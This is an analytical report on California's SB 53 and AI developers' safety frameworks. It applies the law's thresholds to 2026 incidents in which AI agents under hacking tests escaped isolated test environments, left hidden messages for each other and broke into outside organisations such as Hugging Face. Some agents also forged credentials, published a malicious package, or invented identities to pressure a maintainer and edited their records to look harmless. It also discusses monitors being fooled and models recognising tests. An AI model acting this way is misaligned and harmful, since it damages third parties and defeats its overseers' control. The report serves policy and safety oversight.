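Much of this goes beyond what the Act requires. An employee who uses an unfiltered model to design a pathogen fits the weapons clause, and a model that copies itself to an outside server fits the clause on evading control. But a model that quietly corrupts the company's safety research harms nobody directly, so the developer has to assess that risk only if it can see a path from the corrupted research to a disaster above the threshold. The pace at which AI takes over AI research is even further from the definition, because speeding up research is not among the conduct the definition lists. A company could write a complete summary for Cal OES that omits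 the figures many researchers most want to see.

### What companies publish

Some companies have published such figures voluntarily, and Charnock and colleagues collected several examples. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that its staff had used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development, and that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive on average. These disclosures are useful, but they include little about how closely people supervised the work.

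Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to what the researchers ask for. The company gives figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

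Evidence is harder to publish than conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, much of which was open to more than one interpretation.

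Cal OES could receive evidence like this without competitors seeing it, because the law keeps the summaries confidential. But a developer has to send the office only a summary, and only of assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic could argue that a study of how fast its research is going is not such an assessment. The Attorney General could answer that METR also drew conclusions about risk, and that "any assessment" covers the parts of the study that deal with catastrophic harm.

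## How developers have turned the definition into thresholds

SB 53 sets how much harm counts as catastrophic, but each large developer decides how capable a model must be before treating it as a possible cause of such harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set those capability levels in two documents, one written to comply with the law and one for the company's own policy. Each company's two documents define words like "catastrophic" and "severe" differently, and the Act's duty to follow a framework applies only to the document written to comply with the law.

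### A legal document and a voluntary one

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic describes the framework as a system of tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. It has since added harmful manipulation to that description.

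Anthropic's older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets a much higher bar for catastrophe. In a footnote, the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. But when Anthropic proposed new legislation in June, it recommended SB 53's definition to lawmakers. The two positions are compatible because a regulator needs a harm it can count, which a company doesn't need when ranking its own concerns.

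OpenAI made the same split on 28 May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says that its *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it "will" work with outside evaluators when that is available and feasible. In the legal document, it writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. If OpenAI released a model without any outside testing, it would arguably break its own policy, but the Attorney General could not point to a broken promise in the legal document.

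Anthropic's voluntary policy has also become less binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original version, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. That is a serious argument, but it means that of the two documents, the state can hold Anthropic only to the compliance framework.

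### The frameworks side by side

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote the versions in the table before Newsom signed SB 53, so those versions could not have adopted its definition. Google DeepMind has since issued a 2026 version. To satisfy the Act, each company would need either a later document or an argument that the older one already covers catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

| Framework | Uses the Act's definition? | Size of harm | Weapons help | Unsupervised attack or crime | Evading control |
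|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework*, December 2025 | Yes, as its SB 53 document | The Act's | Tiers for all four kinds of weapon | Tiers for cyber offence | Tiers for sabotage and loss of control |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | No | Existential or global | Two thresholds, chemical and biological only | None | Sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
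| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Mostly | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Three tiers | Three cyber tiers; the four crimes come under loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | No | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "High" and "Critical" levels, chemical and biological only | "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber | No full category |
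| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3, September 2025 | No | "Severe", with no figure | One level, for all four kinds | One level for cyber | Two exploratory levels |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* 1.1, February 2025 | No | "Catastrophic", with no figure | Chemical and biological scenarios | Cyber scenarios, including large-scale fraud | None |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | No | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Limit on answers to dangerous questions | No numerical limit | Limit on dishonesty in a test |

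OpenAI's legal document is the closest to the Act in wording, but it leaves out serious injuries, as two of the Legislature's own summaries did. It defines the risks it covers as "including" a model's material contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". The document is probably still legally adequate, because "including" leaves room for other severe harms and the introduction refers to catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. But a staff member who reads only the definition could overlook serious injuries when deciding which scenarios to test.

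OpenAI's framework also covers internal use only in part. It applies to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal models, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires a large developer to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general. Suppose an employee uses an unreleased model without the usual filters to plan a nerve gas attack. OpenAI has not deployed that model externally, and the model has not got around oversight, so on a literal reading the framework does not cover the scenario, although the Act requires OpenAI to have a process for it.

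### Thresholds for weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the meaning of "expert-level assistance" that concerns the skill the help replaces. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. OpenAI's middle tier, which uses the 2021 baseline, is very similar.

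A model that mainly helps experts can therefore stay in OpenAI's lowest tier. OpenAI's description of that tier includes lowering barriers for experts, troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. If a model helps a trained chemist find a mistake in making a nerve agent, the Act probably covers that help, but OpenAI would put the model in the same tier as one that finds him journal articles.

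Anthropic's higher threshold covers help with new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic measures this help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, whereas the Act compares information from a model with what is available from sources other than foundation models.

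Radiological and nuclear weapons get less attention than biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's legal document has one set of tiers for all four kinds of weapon, but the middle tier mentions only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material, so it cannot study the subject fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for nuclear weapons but much weaker ones for radiological weapons, which can spread ordinary radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In the planning study by Gupta and colleagues, radiological attacks were the only kind on which a frontier model gave non-experts material help.

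Meta's 2025 framework set a stricter causal test than the Act. Its top level, at which the company promised to stop development, applied when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5% would hardly enable the attack uniquely, but it might well contribute to it materially, which is the Act's test. Meta's lower level, for "significant uplift", was much closer to the Act. At that level, the company would hold back a release and add safeguards.

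xAI's limits are numerical, which makes them easy to check, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, reports two of them. xAI's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

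The biology limit measures how often the model refuses, not what it knows. A model just under the limit might still help a patient attacker. If its answers to 20 rephrased questions were independent, the chance that it would answer at least one is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

In practice the answers would not be independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next. But the limit is still an average over a set of questions, and an attacker needs only the few answers they don't already have.

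### Thresholds for attacks and for evading control

OpenAI's cyber tiers cover more than the Act does, because they include help for human hackers. A model reaches the middle tier if it can run a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful weaknesses automatically. It reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

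OpenAI's top tier is the closest match for an unsupervised cyberattack, but it covers only difficult attacks. SB 53 doesn't require an attack to be new or its target to be well defended. An agent that used a well-known method on a badly protected water company could poison 200 people, yet OpenAI puts help with known attack methods in its lowest-risk tier. A developer that tested only for the top tier could miss simple attacks that the Act also covers.

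OpenAI puts the Act's four crimes under loss of control, which it defines as including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Its tiers for loss of control describe how well a model does complex work and how reliably it evades monitoring, but they don't mention these crimes. A model in the lowest tier could still empty a company's bank accounts if someone gave it the passwords and a vague instruction.

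Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Its nearest threshold for evading control covers AI systems that staff rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic is mainly concerned with models that could manipulate how the company trains their successors. That is a real danger, though the Act covers it only indirectly. The threshold would not cover an escaped agent that shut down a hospital network and killed 70 patients.

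Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is more gradual. A model reaches the framework's exploratory levels when its reasoning and stealth are good enough that the company can no longer rule out the model undermining human control. These levels measure ability before any harm happens, much as the Act's framework duty does, but Google DeepMind gave no figure for the harm that might follow.

### The gap between 50 deaths and thousands

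OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* still uses the higher harm figure. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI called the framework its foundation in May 2026, and Charnock and colleagues still cited the 2025 version when they quoted it in September. In its legal document, OpenAI warns that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

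If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the two standards differ by these factors:

2,000 ÷ 51 ≈ 39 times as many people

$200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200 times as much money

The $6.3 billion Binance theft would have had to be about 32 times larger to count as severe under the *Preparedness Framework*. A biological attack that killed 800 people would also meet the Act's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's voluntary standard is wider in one respect, because it counts every kind of economic damage. An outage that cost the economy $300 billion in lost output but harmed no property would count as severe harm under OpenAI's standard but not as a catastrophic risk under the Act.

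The gap matters when a smaller disaster takes less skill to cause than a larger one, because a threshold drawn for the larger disaster will then be too high to catch the smaller one. A crude chemical attack that kills 60 people in a closed room takes much less skill than an attack that kills thousands across a city, and stealing $1.5 billion from one company takes much less than doing $200 billion of damage to a whole economy. The gap matters little for viruses. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus could contribute to 60 deaths or to 60,000, depending on the virus and on luck, so a threshold drawn for the larger disaster also catches the smaller one.

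OpenAI appears to have reused thresholds from its older *Preparedness Framework* in its new *Frontier Governance Framework*. The new middle and top tiers for cyber offence use nearly the same words as the old High and Critical levels, and the new middle tier for weapons matches the old High level. The company lowered the harm figure from thousands of deaths to 50 without visibly lowering the level of capability that triggers concern. The Act probably allows this, because it sets no standard for thresholds. A critic could still argue that thresholds written for thousands of deaths don't identify every capability that "could pose a catastrophic risk" in the Act's sense.

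### Claude Opus 5.5 from threshold to published summary

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a technical report, the *System Card* (2026). The company writes that it tested the model's risks as outlined in both the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, so the card shows how the company applies the two together. The findings below come from the card's executive summary.

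| Question | What Anthropic reported | Nearest part of the Act | Does it answer the Act's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1)? | Treated as yes | Weapons help | Largely |
| Can it replace leading specialists on new weapons (CB-2)? | No | Weapons help | Only for attacks on the scale of COVID-19 |
| Can it automate AI research? | Far from replacing the company's researchers | None | No |
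| Might it cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims its makers did not intend)? | The risk is low | Evading control; unsupervised attack or crime | Only if "catastrophic" has the Act's meaning |
| How good is it at hacking? | As good as or better than Claude Mythos 5.1 on every test reported; no sign of new offensive abilities | Unsupervised cyberattack | Only in part |

The finding on known weapons comes closest to the statutory term. Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed a capability threshold, then released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. SB 53 does not forbid such a release. Anthropic's phrase "treat as" is cautious because the largest public laboratory trial had found no clear help for novices from mid-2025 models, so the company was acting on a possibility it could not rule out.

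For the threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. The two differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Opus 5.5 therefore probably cannot help design a new pandemic pathogen, but the comparison doesn't address an attack by a skilled team using a known agent, which the Act also covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, agreed that the later model had not crossed this threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

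The misalignment finding is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote that the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", and referred readers to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). There the company argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from any remaining misalignment. It also lists ways this case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

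Before the summer, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". When it released Mythos 5.1, it explained that it had raised the rating to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. But a reader can't tell which meaning of "catastrophic" the summary uses. If it uses the one in the voluntary policy, the risk of global catastrophe could be low while the risk that an escaped agent steals $2 billion is considerably higher. A sentence written for the Act would give the risk of a disaster above the Act's thresholds.

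The cyber finding has a similar problem. A model doesn't need new offensive abilities to wipe a badly protected company's records, and the summary doesn't assess how large a loss the model could cause without supervision. Anthropic reports that it temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), but this mostly protects against human attackers, and the Act doesn't cover cyberattacks that humans supervise.

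Some of the results concern manipulation, which the EU Code covers but SB 53 does not. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better than Claude Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign.

SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to publish any of this, since Opus 5.5 could be below the law's computing threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not depend on how much computation was used to train a model.

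### A threshold with no counterpart in the Act

The level that has caused the most discussion this autumn concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, progress is normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power each year:

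3 (more computing power) × 3 (better methods) = 9

9 × 9 = 81 in one year at double the pace

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that the company had met the threshold. It based that decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

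Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic plans strong measures for this level, including logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, and at least one outside review of its published risk reports. Reaching the threshold does not trigger a requirement for any of these measures under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not list faster research. A company can therefore announce that it has passed the most serious threshold in its own policy without changing its obligations to California.

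### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated it as the first of its models to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as requiring a model at that level to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against misuse by customers, and said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misbehaviour.

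OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself over long periods. It judged from indirect tests that the model lacked this autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

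The dispute is over who gets to interpret a company's promises. The Midas Project's best point is that a company shouldn't be able to resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after the release, since the public relied on what it had written. OpenAI's best point is that the safeguards exist to contain a model that acts alone, so requiring them for a model that cannot do so would serve no purpose. But OpenAI had no direct test of whether a model could act alone. A company that cannot measure whether an exception applies has a weak basis for relying on it, so the Midas Project's reading is the safer one for a developer to follow.

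The same complaint would be harder to bring now because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less specific. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards tailored to each model's capability and deployment, but does not tie any cyber tier to safeguards against the model itself.

The complaint also fits ARI's argument that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An outside group found a mismatch by comparing two public documents. It could not have checked a promise about internal testing this way, because the evidence would have been inside the company.

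### Independent ratings

The most detailed public rating of developers' safety frameworks comes from researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

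Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

| Part of the framework | Best practice across companies | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
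| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Act sets no probability for a "material" risk, and most of the companies haven't either. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have limits. They scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, and measured the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Some of the scoring required judgment. The comparison with nuclear power is also demanding for an industry whose risk management is only a few years old. The scores date from 2025, before either Anthropic or OpenAI had a separate document for SB 53, so they indicate where the companies started under the Act but don't assess the frameworks that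 now bind them.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for the companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold the companies to account. They also noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's framework, which the Midas Project's complaint has confirmed.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rated laws rather than companies, based on whether outsiders have enough access to check the claims each law calls for. Of the seven laws and policies in their main comparison, only SB 53 got the worst rating. They mainly argue that tests of behaviour alone can't verify claims that something is absent, because a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

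That argument affects the three kinds of listed conduct very differently. Testers can show that a model can give expert-level help with a weapon, because the help appears in its answers. It is much harder to show that a model will not evade control, because a model that would do so might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Anthropic's finding that misalignment risk is "low" is therefore weaker evidence than its finding that Opus 5.5 can help with known weapons, however it defines "catastrophic".

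Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 is probably too harsh. They wrote that the Legislature dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047, but SB 53 has them too. They also judged access by what evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025, before companies began to let outsiders work inside their offices. SB 53 requires developers to assess a risk and summarise the result, not to prove that the risk is absent. But readers of those summaries still need to know which findings a test could have proved wrong.

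## The 2026 break-ins by AI models, tested against the definition

During 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, and no losses near $1 billion. The Act's reporting duty depends mostly on harm that has already happened, so it probably did not apply. But the break-ins matter a great deal for the Act's assessment duties, which concern harm that might happen.

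### What the models did

The most serious case is OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began in May, when models in training got around the limits on their isolated test computers. They left messages for one another and reached the internet, neither of which was allowed. One team noticed some of this in late May. The messages and traffic contributed to an outage in early July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the team had seen, and they resumed testing after repairing the affected service.

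The agents began getting out again on 8 July. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on the unsolved exercises looked for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, and over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff discovered the activity through a security alert that day, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the same episode.

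Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three break-ins by three Claude models. Each model's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
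- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

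On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Irregular's reply that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape". In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Google confirmed a similar case in September, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

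The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

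### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters that make up the model), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
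2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

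The first three all require actual harm. The deception category doesn't, but it requires evidence that a much larger harm has become more likely.

These rules leave some surprising gaps:

- A thief copies the weights of a company's best model, and nobody has been hurt yet. The company does not have to report the theft.
- An agent escapes its developer's control and wipes $900 million of records. Nobody is injured, so the loss-of-control category does not apply, and the damage is below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk has materialised in full.
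- An agent escapes and causes an accident that breaks one person's arm. The developer must report it, since one bodily injury is enough.

In the $900 million case, the Attorney General could argue that a catastrophic risk had partly materialised and that the Act requires only some "harm". This argument is weak because the risk in question is by definition a risk of losses above $1 billion.

Legislators narrowed the wording in the final amendments, which limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. If loss of control was one of those categories, the earlier wording would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

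Developers may report lesser events voluntarily. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face's staff could have filed a report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Two break-ins, element by element

The table applies the definition of catastrophic risk to the break-in at Hugging Face and to Mythos 5's malicious package.

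| Element | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: the malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Unknown. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Unconfirmed, though outsiders think Mythos models probably pass 10^26 operations |
| No meaningful human supervision | Met | Met |
| Cyberattack | Met | Met |
| Evading control | Met, on the better view | Probably not |
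| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Not met | Not met |
| Foreseeable beforehand | Arguably, from late May | Less clearly |
| Foreseeable now | Yes | Yes |

**Supervision.** OpenAI wrote that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Staff had chosen the exercises and started the runs, but an initial instruction is not enough supervision to exclude an attack from the clause. OpenAI's best argument is that its security team intervened on 5 July, when it blocked one route and removed exposed credentials. But the team was dealing with a broken service, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. OpenAI's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

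Mythos 5 also worked without any human turns in the conversation. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody watched them live.

**Cyberattack.** Both models had orders to hack practice targets, but neither victim was a practice target or had agreed to take part. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. This does not affect whether it carried out a cyberattack because, under the Act, whether a human would be guilty matters only for murder, assault, extortion and theft.

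Whether the models believed they were in a simulation would matter for theft, because a person who sincerely thought the money was imaginary would not be a thief. While trying to set up an account for the package, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. In July Anthropic accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. It had re-run the model from points in the middle of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that real harm was possible, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A person who ignored such hints would struggle to convince a jury that they had made an honest mistake.

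**Control.** OpenAI had isolated its models to keep them off other people's computers, and they broke through that isolation, which is evasion on any ordinary reading. OpenAI could still stop the runs once it knew about them. Mythos 5 used access that Anthropic had left open by mistake. Anthropic had lost control of where the model could go, but through its own configuration error rather than anything the model did. It found no attempt by the model to escape the test environment, conceal evidence or evade oversight.

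Neither incident came close to causing $1 billion in damage. OpenAI reported that its incident involved limited private data and stolen credentials, and Anthropic's package reached 15 systems.

OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the attack, so a reasonable developer could probably have foreseen another escape. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in earlier models, but it wrote that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release tests. A similar break-in would now be foreseeable to both companies.

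### Was either incident reportable?

Nobody stole a frontier model's weights, nobody was hurt and no loss exceeded $1 billion, so only the deception category remains.

The question is closer for OpenAI than it first appears. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, so it would struggle to argue that the incident did not demonstrate an increase in catastrophic risk.

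The incident fits the word "deceptive" least well, because breaking into a system is not in itself deceptive. The agents used forged credentials to pass as administrators, which is a kind of deception, and they hid messages in unexpected places. But OpenAI's account suggests that they used those places because other agents could read them, and it does not describe agents lying to staff. The incident probably fell short of the definition's plain wording, although a court that construed the Act liberally could count the forged credentials.

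The Anthropic case is easier. The category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and Mythos 5 deceived the package registry and its users, not Anthropic. In the British case, the agent invented identities to fool an outside maintainer and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That was some of the clearest deception of the year, but it falls outside the category for the same reason.

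If the incidents had been reportable, the deadlines would have changed little. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, and it went public on 21 July. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and published them six days later. Discovery took longer, and the reporting duty would not have sped it up because it starts only once a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that exposed them, and Anthropic found its January case in August.

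### Was there a catastrophic risk to assess?

An incident that harmed few people can still be good evidence about one that would harm many. Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour. If it had stayed up for a week and spread at the same rate, the number of infected systems would have been:

15 × 24 × 7 = 2,520

The average loss would then have to be about $397,000 per system to reach $1 billion. An obscure package would probably not keep spreading at that rate, especially since some of the first installers were automated scanners. But the agent in the British test was trying to alter a project that people already used, and malicious code in a popular project can reach thousands of organisations through one update. This kind of attack is the most likely to count as a single incident. The institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended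 on human vigilance.

The probability does not have to be high. Suppose a developer expects two escapes a year on the scale of the one at OpenAI, and thinks that one in 1,000 such escapes would cause more than $1 billion of damage:

2 × 1/1,000 = 1/500 a year

These figures are invented, and no developer has published real ones. But many people would call a yearly risk of 1 in 500 material when the harm is that large.

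Anthropic's later tests support taking the risk seriously. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems. It also found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitors that nothing was real.

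OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. That is reassuring about customers' use, but internal tests ran without those protections, and the Act also covers internal use.

A large developer could have no critical safety incident to report to Cal OES and still have a catastrophic risk to assess, provided that the model is a frontier model. OpenAI said in July that its safety bodies would review the incident under its *Preparedness Framework*. If they considered how much harm a similar escape could do, the review seems to be an assessment that belongs in OpenAI's next confidential summary. Cal OES may therefore have received an account of the incident through the duty to submit summaries, rather than the incident-reporting duty that was the focus of debate.

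### The reactions

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported on 9 September that the state did not think the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's reporting threshold. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Wiener has a good case here. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a critical failure of technical controls, which describes the break-in at Hugging Face well. But SB 1047 had the same computing threshold as SB 53, plus a minimum training cost. If OpenAI's main model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Sam McCandlish's remarks about the threshold seem to assume, SB 1047 would probably not have covered it either.

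In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin reported that its main proposal was to cover models still in training or evaluation. This would extend developers' duties without changing the definition of catastrophic risk, which already includes risks from developing a model. The change might have helped in July, because a developer that had to review its safeguards before running hacking tests would have had to ask why its monitors were off.

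Attorney General Rob Bonta said on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Hugging Face incident, and called the work a top priority (Cheng 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He announced no case. Although the break-in was probably not reportable, he could still bring a case if he found that OpenAI had broken a promise about testing or internal use in its published framework. That would be hard, because the framework covers internal models only "in some cases" and contains few specific promises.

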